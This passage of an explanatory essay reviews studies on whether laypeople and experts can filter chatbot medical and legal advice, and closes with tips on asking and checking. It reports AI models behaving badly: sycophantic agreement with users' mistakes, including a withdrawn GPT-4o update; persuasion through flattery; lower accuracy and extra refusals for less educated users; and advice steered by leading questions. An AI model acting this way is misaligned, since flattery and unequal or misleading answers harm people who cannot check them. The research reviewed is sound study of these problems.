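In other experiments, laypeople judge a finished answer instead of talking with a chatbot. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, and also had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, which the researchers sorted into high and low accuracy. 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without being told who had written them.

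| Laypeople's ratings | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Laypeople rated the accurate AI answers a little higher than the inaccurate ones on every measure, so they may have noticed some difference. But they still rated the inaccurate answers "valid" 87% of the time, and scored them about the same as the doctors' answers.

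The "low accuracy" label is rough, however. It covered any answer that most of the physicians rated "maybe" or worse. Those physicians apparently knew that AI had written the answers, whereas other physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's and the doctors' answers as about equally accurate. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their label. The doctors' answers also often had typing errors and abrupt phrasing that made them hard to read. GPT-3 is very old, but its age matters less here because the experiment tested the readers rather than the model.

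A small test with newer chatbots had a similar result. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople (average age about 25) rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT best for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople liked all three chatbots about equally. They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate, but they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With only ten lay raters, either pattern could be due to chance.

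Laypeople also respond well to AI answers about law. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o and UK lawyers answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. Fifty people who didn't know who had written the answers gave GPT-4o an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. When another group could see who had written each answer, the difference was no longer significant.

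In a third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or a language model had written each legal answer, and did better than chance. Shekar's participants were right only about half the time when they guessed the source of medical answers. But recognising AI text is different from recognising bad advice, and Schneiders and colleagues did not have the legal answers graded for accuracy.

Some of the published answers do differ in substance. One question came from someone whose council had refused permission for a metal fence and objected to its colour. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits doesn't need planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. GPT-4o advised following the council's directions and consulting a specialist lawyer. A reader who took that advice might pay for a lawyer and give up a fence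 they were entitled to build.

The paper prints three pairs of answers in full. GPT-4o recommended getting legal advice in all three, while the lawyers, who were unpaid and had no client to win, recommended it in one. Training on law firms' marketing could produce this difference, but so could post-training that rewards caution, and three pairs are too few to establish a pattern. In any case, a reader who saw only GPT-4o's answer would have little reason to suspect that a lawyer might not recommend getting legal advice.

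### Learning whom to trust

People who can't judge an answer might still learn from experience whether a chatbot is reliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the most demanding one, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated how confident they were. They then got advice on five of the questions. About half of the students got it in a conversation with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer.

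On the first four questions, the adviser argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many of the students who had conversations gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

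| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust the bad adviser when they got feedback. The adviser's record made no clear difference without feedback, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Random changes of mind would have produced only about 3%.

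Students who knew that their adviser had been right four times were more likely to follow its wrong advice than students who had no feedback. An adviser with a good record can still be wrong on a particular question. Someone whose chatbot has given sound advice about tenancy deposits and sore throats may therefore be less prepared for a bad answer about surgery.

The students had some ability to tell right advice from wrong on questions where they already felt confident. The first four questions were of this kind, and when the adviser disagreed with students who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, the final question was one the student felt unsure about. On that question, advisers persuaded 88% to 90% of students, whatever the adviser's record, and were no more persuasive when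 they were right. People who ask a chatbot about law or medicine are probably more like the unsure students, because they usually ask about things they don't know.

The arguments themselves had a large effect. On the final question, 42% of students who had a conversation changed their minds, compared with 17% of those who saw only a message stating which answer was correct, with no explanation or chance to reply. A user who asks a chatbot to justify its advice may therefore become more convinced of a wrong answer.

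Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback is rare outside the laboratory. The result of dietary or financial advice may take years to appear, and many other things can affect it. Back pain often improves whether or not the advice was good. As with other credence goods, the user may never learn enough to adjust their trust.

The experiments probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary chatbot misleads people. They instructed GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, whereas a commercial chatbot normally tries to give the right answer. The students had nothing at stake and couldn't look anything up, and logic puzzles differ from health decisions. A fourth experiment used GPT-5 and American adults instead of students. GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers given the same task. But everyone in that experiment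 got feedback, so it didn't test whether adults without feedback would also ignore an adviser's record.

### When the chatbot agrees with a mistake

Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A related problem is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied its effect on 24 students new to machine learning. Each student tried to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1, but one endorsed the student's misconceptions and the other corrected them.

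With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs, relied more on unhelpful advice, and did significantly worse at repairing the program. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

These students had more feedback than most people who ask for advice, because they could run the program and see how well it worked. But they couldn't tell from a poor score whether the problem was the chatbot, their own work or the difficulty of the task. The experiment was small, and the researchers had designed the chatbots to differ sharply. It also tested the effect of agreeing with students' mistakes, so it can't show whether praise alone does harm.

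OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively agreeable. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ratings from users who don't notice the problem can't correct it and may make it worse.

In medicine, the mistaken belief may be the patient's own explanation of the symptoms. Several participants in the Oxford trial asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model discussed. The Florida man alleges a similar problem in his lawsuit over GPT-4o's advice.

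### Whether the Oxford result still holds

The models in the Oxford trial were more than two years old by late 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

Newer systems can do better at getting information from patients. Brodeur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients chat with AMIE, a Google research system, in the days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE interviewed the patients, so they didn't have to guess which symptoms mattered. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and one of its top three was correct in 75%. But the trial had no comparison group, and patients discussed the list with a clinician, so they didn't have to choose from it alone.

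*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial with 802 American adults in Google's health app. Some used a chatbot that guided them through preparing for an appointment, and others a plain chatbot built on the same model. Both the patients and the clinicians who reviewed the conversations preferred the guided version, which took proper account of the patient's health context in 98.9% of cases, compared with 90.4% for the plain chatbot. But the clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a patient's satisfaction was a poor guide to what a clinician would think of the conversation. This may be partly because the advice was consistently safe, which left few serious faults for patients to notice.

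There is also some evidence of better decisions. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on an AI symptom-assessment platform. Patients felt less uncertain after using it. They also made more appropriate decisions about seeking care, which chatbot users in the Oxford trial did not. Symptom checkers usually ask a structured series of questions, though, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot that relies on the user to describe the problem.

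People also use chatbots differently in daily life than in the Oxford trial. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that they used chatbots to understand medical terms, communicate with clinicians and get emotional support, as well as to make decisions. The study didn't measure whether the advice was accurate. But a patient who takes a chatbot's suggestion to a doctor has a chance to correct a mistake that the trial would have counted as a final answer.

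The Oxford percentages are therefore out of date for chatbots in late 2026. Newer models give fewer wrong answers, and systems that ask good questions can recover much of the information that participants left out. The finding that people are poor at filtering is more likely to hold, because it depends on what laypeople know, and the recent comparisons of lay and expert ratings are consistent with it. But poor filtering matters less as models improve. If 34% of a chatbot's suggestions are correct, a user who can't filter at all will accept a wrong one about two thirds of the time, but if 95% are correct, the same user will do so only 5% of the time.

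A larger trial could show how much has changed. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial registration, describes a comparison of laypeople who assessed medical scenarios using either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. The trial enrolled 6,360 people, nearly five times as many as the Oxford trial, and finished in July 2025.

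## Can professionals filter the answers?

The averaging claim leads to the conclusion that a user needs expertise to sort good answers from bad, which assumes that experts can sort them. Expertise doesn't guarantee this, since hundreds of lawyers have submitted court filings that cite cases a chatbot invented. Court records don't show how many lawyers noticed such errors before filing, but experiments can count both those who catch the errors and those who miss them.

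### Two measures of a good filter

Suppose a doctor answers a question, sees a chatbot's answer, and may then change her mind. To measure how well she judges the advice, researchers use the cases where exactly one of them was right, since the other cases reveal little. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong adopts correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right rejects incorrect advice.

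Someone who copies every answer scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, and someone who ignores every answer scores the reverse. A perfect filter would score 100% on both. Reporting only one score can mislead, because anything that makes people more trusting tends to raise AI reliance and lower self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives an example, using similar measures, in which changing how advice was displayed affected how much people trusted it but not how well they judged it. With one display, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode incorrect advice 43.8% of the time. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%.

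### Physicians with a dermatology assistant

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. The team built an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages with its answer. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and gave a final answer.

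The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time (110 of 171 cases) and resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time (31 of 48). They were filtering the advice, since someone who switched at random 64% of the time would have resisted incorrect advice only 36% of the time.

Even so, the physicians would have scored higher by copying. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians saved 31 right answers that copying would have lost, but they passed up 61 of CORA's right answers, and in six more cases they abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. In general, choosing when to switch beats copying only if

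s > (1 − AI reliance) / (1 − AI reliance + self-reliance)

where s is how often the person was the one who was right, counting only cases where exactly one of the two was. For these physicians, the right-hand side is about 36%, while s was 48 out of 219, or 22%. As assistants improve, s falls, so a professional has to filter better just to match copying. The formula treats all errors as equal, though, which is reasonable for an exam but not for patients.

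Citations had a strong connection with what the physicians did.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after being wrong | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resisted incorrect advice after being right | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

It was sensible overall to trust CORA more when a passage seemed to support its answer. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found support, compared with 65.8% on the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

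The 34.8% is imprecise because there were so few cases, with a 95% interval from 17% to 53%. The physicians also saw CORA's answer before rating the passages, so those it had already persuaded may have given higher ratings. To show that citations cause the problem, researchers would have to attach good and bad passages to answers at random.

The study had no separate control group either. Every physician answered each question alone and then with CORA, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice, or from reading textbook passages that an ordinary search would also have found. The questions came from the 45.5% of a larger set that CORA classified as having enough source material, so its answers were probably better than they would be on questions in general.

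### Novices and experts with the same advice

If expertise helps professionals filter out bad advice, those with more of it should be better protected. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this with 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

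| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists in all three experience groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so experience helped mainly when the advice was wrong. Yet even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

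Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report that doctors were much more resistant to wrong advice. Participants judged photographs of skin conditions with help from an AI. Explanations written by a language model made laypeople much less accurate when the AI was wrong, whereas wrong advice barely changed the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians. But the laypeople only had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole, while the physicians had to name the disease. The physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

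The team also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. The share of people who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 13 points. The difference is modest, and some of it may reflect knowledge of skin diseases rather than judgement about AI, because a student who rejected a wrong suggestion and then named another wrong disease would still count as deferring to the AI.

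The physicians' resistance also depended on when they saw the advice. Among those given a language model's explanation, seeing it before making their own diagnosis raised the share who deferred to it by 19 percentage points. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. Experts who read the explanation first may lose some of that advantage.

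When specialists change their answers to match an AI's, they can even introduce slightly more errors than they correct. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analyses 560 assessments in which pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. The experts changed their verdict to match the AI's in only 67 cases, correcting an error in 29 and overturning a right answer in 38.

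### Rejecting good advice, and repairing bad advice

Experts also leave good advice unused. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it. The trial doesn't show how much of the gap between the model alone and the physicians with access to it came from rejecting good answers and how much from asking poor questions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in two later trials benefited from AI but still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

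Other fields provide more direct evidence of rejection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and novices saw the same AI suggestions about tutoring. The novices accepted more wrong suggestions but were more accurate overall, because the tutors rejected some correct ones. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. The advice was always appropriate, but participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the experiment went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own opinion. However, these participants rated their own expertise and may not have had much.

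Professionals sometimes have good reason to reject advice that matches the textbook. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that a model can freely list every test and referral, while a doctor has to ration them. The study's nine primary care physicians adopted some of the AI's suggestions but not others, and made very few harmful changes to their plans. One rejected a recommendation to start a thyroid drug when no second test had yet confirmed the diagnosis.

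Experts can also improve on advice instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases in which an AI system often advised badly. Always following its recommended treatment would have given the best choice in 31.8% of decisions, but physicians who saw the recommendation made the best choice in 56.3%. Physicians without AI did so in 47.1%, and the difference between 47.1% and 56.3% could be due to chance.

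Seeing a recommendation made the physicians more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and this effect was not clearly weaker when the recommendation was poor. They still did better than the system because, when its advice was poor, they tended to choose a slightly different plan, such as one with a little more or less fluid. Patients can ignore a chatbot's treatment plan if they distrust it, but they usually can't adjust it in this way.

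### Law students as filters

Most of the trials in law have tested students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Newer tools helped more. *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (LawNext, 2025) reports that two AI tools each improved quality on four of six assignments in a trial with 127 students. *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* (Law360) reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% in a later trial with about 100 students.

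Those results describe the quality of finished work, which could improve just because the tools did. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) also examined which AI errors law students accepted. Courts grant default judgments when a defendant, often someone with an old debt, never responds to a lawsuit. The team built an assistant that checks the creditor's papers against seven legal requirements and links each recommendation to quotations from the case file. They randomly assigned 66 students to review cases with or without it.

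Students with the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often than students working alone, on average across the requirements, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided. One requirement was whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued within the time limit. Students alone judged this correctly 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although this could be due to chance.

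This result is better than that of the dermatologists, who did worse than their assistant, and the task may explain the difference. The students were asked what the file contained, so a quotation from it could often settle the question, whereas a textbook passage about rosacea doesn't settle whether a particular patient has it. The students also had 80 minutes of training on the exact rules.

None of these trials tested practising lawyers, who know more than students but may have less time to check a chatbot's answers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers have adopted AI faster than they have learned to judge when to rely on it, and that the evidence they need to make that judgement doesn't exist yet.

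### What a filter needs to know

"Expertise" covers several kinds of knowledge. There is good evidence that knowing the subject and knowing the facts of the case both help professionals filter a chatbot's answers. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to know how models tend to behave, and these trials barely address knowledge of sources' reputations.

Subject knowledge explains the gap between the more and less experienced radiologists, and probably the one between the physicians and the medical students. It also helps people write the request. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 undergraduates read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote a request for legal advice from memory. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, and the others included 68.1%, in messages of similar length. The sample was tiny, and people remember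 their own disputes better than a stranger's, but they still have to know which details matter.

Models rarely make up for missing facts on their own. When Zhang and colleagues gave three models requests that lacked essential details, the models explicitly said so no more than 7.3% of the time, and more than a third of the time they just predicted the verdict. Wrong facts or opinions from a user can also make answers worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models and found that all of them were more likely to put the correct diagnosis in their top three when given expert context from a clinician, and less likely when given misleading context. A professional's advantage therefore lies partly in what they tell the model, and checking only the finished answer can't recover a fact that nobody mentioned.

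The reputation of sources matters most for the averaging claim, because a professional might recognise a clinic's or law firm's sales page that a layperson would think was neutral. Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that the physicians would judge only the text. The other trials didn't vary the reputation of sources or plant marketing claims among the errors. It is therefore unknown how well a dermatologist would resist a wrong answer that came from a cosmetic clinic, or whether a lawyer would object to advice that sends too many people to lawyers.

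People can know that models make mistakes and still accept those mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them saw ChatGPT's unaltered advice on six cases, and the others saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Since the advice was altered in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

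Training may do more to encourage people to use AI than to help them judge it. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave some of 164 law students about ten minutes of training before an exam. Among students allowed to use a language model, training raised the share who did so from 26% to 41% and grades by about a third of a letter grade. Most of the benefit seemed to come from more students using the model, rather than from students using it better, though the estimates were uncertain.

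Being misled might teach people to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. But students who check more will also find more invented citations, so the survey can't show which came first.

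## How to ask, and what to check without expertise

Someone who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge where it came from. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

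Some ways of judging experts are of little use with a chatbot. A novice can't check most of an expert's argument, but can notice which expert answers the other's objections. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply may only show good coaching, and chatbots reply smoothly on every subject. He thought track records might be the best evidence, because people who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. People often never find out whether medical or legal advice was right, and when students got no feedback, an adviser's track record made no clear difference to how much they trusted it.

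Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Agreement is the evidence most likely to mislead someone who reads several web pages. Goldman analysed it with Bayes' rule. If a source X supports a claim, and a second source Y then agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

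P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim true) / P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim false)

If Y copies whatever X writes, Y agrees with probability 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y follows X 80% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often when X is wrong. Twenty clinics that copied one article therefore add no evidence beyond the article itself. Clinics that never read each other can have the same problem if they all profit from the claim, since they would agree whether or not it was true.

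Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects more broadly that scientists properly rely on each other all the time, so it takes expertise to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. He thinks novices can use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. That seems right, and it limits every check below. The checks can help a lot if a reader starts from a national health service or a court's website, but may only lead someone who starts from a supplement seller to other supplement sellers.

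### How much wording matters

Typing errors matter less than tone. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of patients' messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They asked four models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or get something like a lab test. The table shows, in percentage points, how the answers on managing at home differed from those to the original messages.

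| Change to the message | Answer changed | Answer changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful or dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

The 1.0 for typing errors could be due to chance. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the study's main result as a 7 to 9% increase in advice to stay at home, but that figure counts changes in both directions, and the increase in advice to get less care was smaller. MIT News also mentions follow-up work in which the same alterations did not affect human clinicians' accuracy.

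The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are old. A language model also wrote the colourful versions, which were 10 to 15% longer than the originals, so some of the meaning may have changed too. Still, there is no harm in replacing "my head is absolutely killing me" with "the worst headache of my life, which started suddenly an hour ago". The second version is just as alarming and gives the model facts.

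What a chatbot is told about the user can also affect its answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before factual questions. The three models tested, again old ones, answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus declined about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography. A user who wants plain language can ask for the full answer first and a simpler version afterwards, without giving their schooling as the reason.

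Leading questions have a modest effect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments positively and negatively, with questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" A separate model judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to opposite questions.

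The framing lowered the odds of agreement by about a fifth, but most of the disagreement occurred regardless of framing. Some of it may be less serious than it sounds, because the judge counted "higher" and "uncertain" as a disagreement. The framing effect grew over several turns in which the user mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then announced a decision. Technical wording did not protect against it. Yun and colleagues gave every model the right documents, so a leading question could do more harm when it also determines which pages the chatbot finds.

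Many prompting guides recommend giving the chatbot an expert role, such as "Act as an expert lawyer." Zheng, Pei and colleagues tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no general improvement over giving no role (*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, 2024). Basil, Shapiro and colleagues tested six newer models on very hard multiple-choice questions (*Playing Pretend*, 2025). Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, and roles such as a young child often reduced it.

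This may seem odd, because expert wording raises the weight of expert text in the source mixture. The instruction may add little because post-training already makes a chatbot answer in an expert's manner. It also adds no facts about the case, unlike "property damage only, liability admitted". Injury lawyers wrote many of the pages that tell people to hire one, so asking for an expert's answer might make advice about buying a service worse, though neither study tested this.

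### What to put in the question

Giving the chatbot facts about the case helps. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, a physician and the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, blames missing context for poor answers. In medicine, the useful facts include age, when the problem started, how it has changed, other illnesses, pregnancy, and every drug and supplement. In law, they include the place, the dates, who the other party is, what the person has signed, and any letter that mentions a deadline. Place and date are worth including even when they seem irrelevant, because a model may otherwise answer with another country's law or last year's.

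As in the Oxford trial, laypeople often don't know which facts matter, and models rarely point out that one is missing. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking about things patients don't realise are relevant. Until they do, users can tell the chatbot to question them as an expert would: "Before you answer, ask me the questions a housing lawyer would ask."

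The evidence for that sentence is indirect. Google's two systems that guided patients before appointments did well, but their developers had designed them to do this, and an ordinary chatbot may ask several reasonable questions and still miss an important one. A useful follow-up is "Which fact, if it were different, would change your answer?" The reply may mention something the user never considered, such as who owned the other car.

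Giving a chatbot complete information conflicts with protecting privacy. healthdirect's *Using AI to better understand health information*, advice from Australia's government-funded health service, tells people not to share their address, their Medicare number or their full medical history. A user can usually give only the age, symptoms and drugs relevant to the question, but someone who doesn't know what is relevant will sometimes leave out something that matters.

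### Asking again, and asking for the other side

Users can easily check for invented details by asking the same question in a new conversation. A model tends to stay consistent with the earlier text in a conversation, so asking again in the same one is a weaker check. Some products also carry over memory from earlier chats unless the user turns it off.

Goldman's ratio explains what the check can do. If a second answer matches the first, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by

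P(same answer again | right) / P(same answer again | wrong)

Suppose that when a user asks the same question again, a model repeats a real court case it learned in training 90% of the time, but repeats an invented case only 10% of the time. With these hypothetical figures, a repeat multiplies the odds that the case is real by nine, which raises a 50% chance to 90%. Advice that reflects a shared bias, such as "hire a lawyer", might come back 95% of the time whether or not it suits the user's situation. Repetition then leaves the odds unchanged, so even a user who asks ten times learns nothing about whether the advice fits.

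Disagreement between a chatbot's answers is more informative than agreement. If a user asks about a deadline in two fresh conversations and gets different dates, they know to look it up. A chatbot from another company gives a slightly more independent opinion, but it was trained on much of the same web text and may find the same pages when it searches.

A user can also ask for the strongest case against the advice. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to questions about a story. Human judges who could not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

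That is a large improvement, but the debaters could quote from the story and the system confirmed that the quotations were real. Nobody checks quotations this way in an ordinary chat. The experiments with deliberately wrong advisers also showed that a chatbot can argue well for a wrong answer, so it is safer to treat the opposing case as a list of things to look up than to pick whichever side sounds better. For example, a user can check in a minute whether "the state insurance department takes complaints about low offers," but the reassuring claim that "most people with no injuries settle these claims themselves" is hard to check.

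### Fluency, length and confidence

Good writing is a poor guide to accuracy because a model writes equally well when it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

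The probabilities the models gave to different answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people could after reading the explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to match those probabilities, so that a doubtful answer began with something like "I'm not sure", people estimated more accurately whether the answers were right.

Ordinary users don't see those probabilities. They can ask "How sure are you?", but the reply is also generated text and may not match the probabilities. A reply that expresses doubt is a good reason to check the answer, but a claim of 95% certainty or a long answer with neat headings doesn't make checking unnecessary.

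### Leaving the answer

Professional fact-checkers quickly leave an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about its publisher, a habit called lateral reading. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students assess websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American paediatricians, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Many of the historians and most of the students did not, because they stayed on the pages and both looked professional.

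People can learn the habit fairly quickly. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 499 high school students. Those who had six lessons in it improved significantly more at judging websites than those in ordinary classes. The trial didn't involve chatbots, which are harder to check when they answer without links, because the reader has no publisher to look up. Asking for sources helps, since it makes some systems much more likely to search.

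Searching can also mislead. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found that searching the web while judging recent news stories made people more likely to believe the false ones, mainly when the search brought up low-quality pages. This is Levy's problem in practice. Someone who searches for a clinic's own phrase, such as the brand name of a treatment, will mostly find that clinic and its imitators. It works better to search for the name of the business together with "complaint", "lawsuit" or "warning letter", and to look up the treatment on a public health site chosen beforehand.

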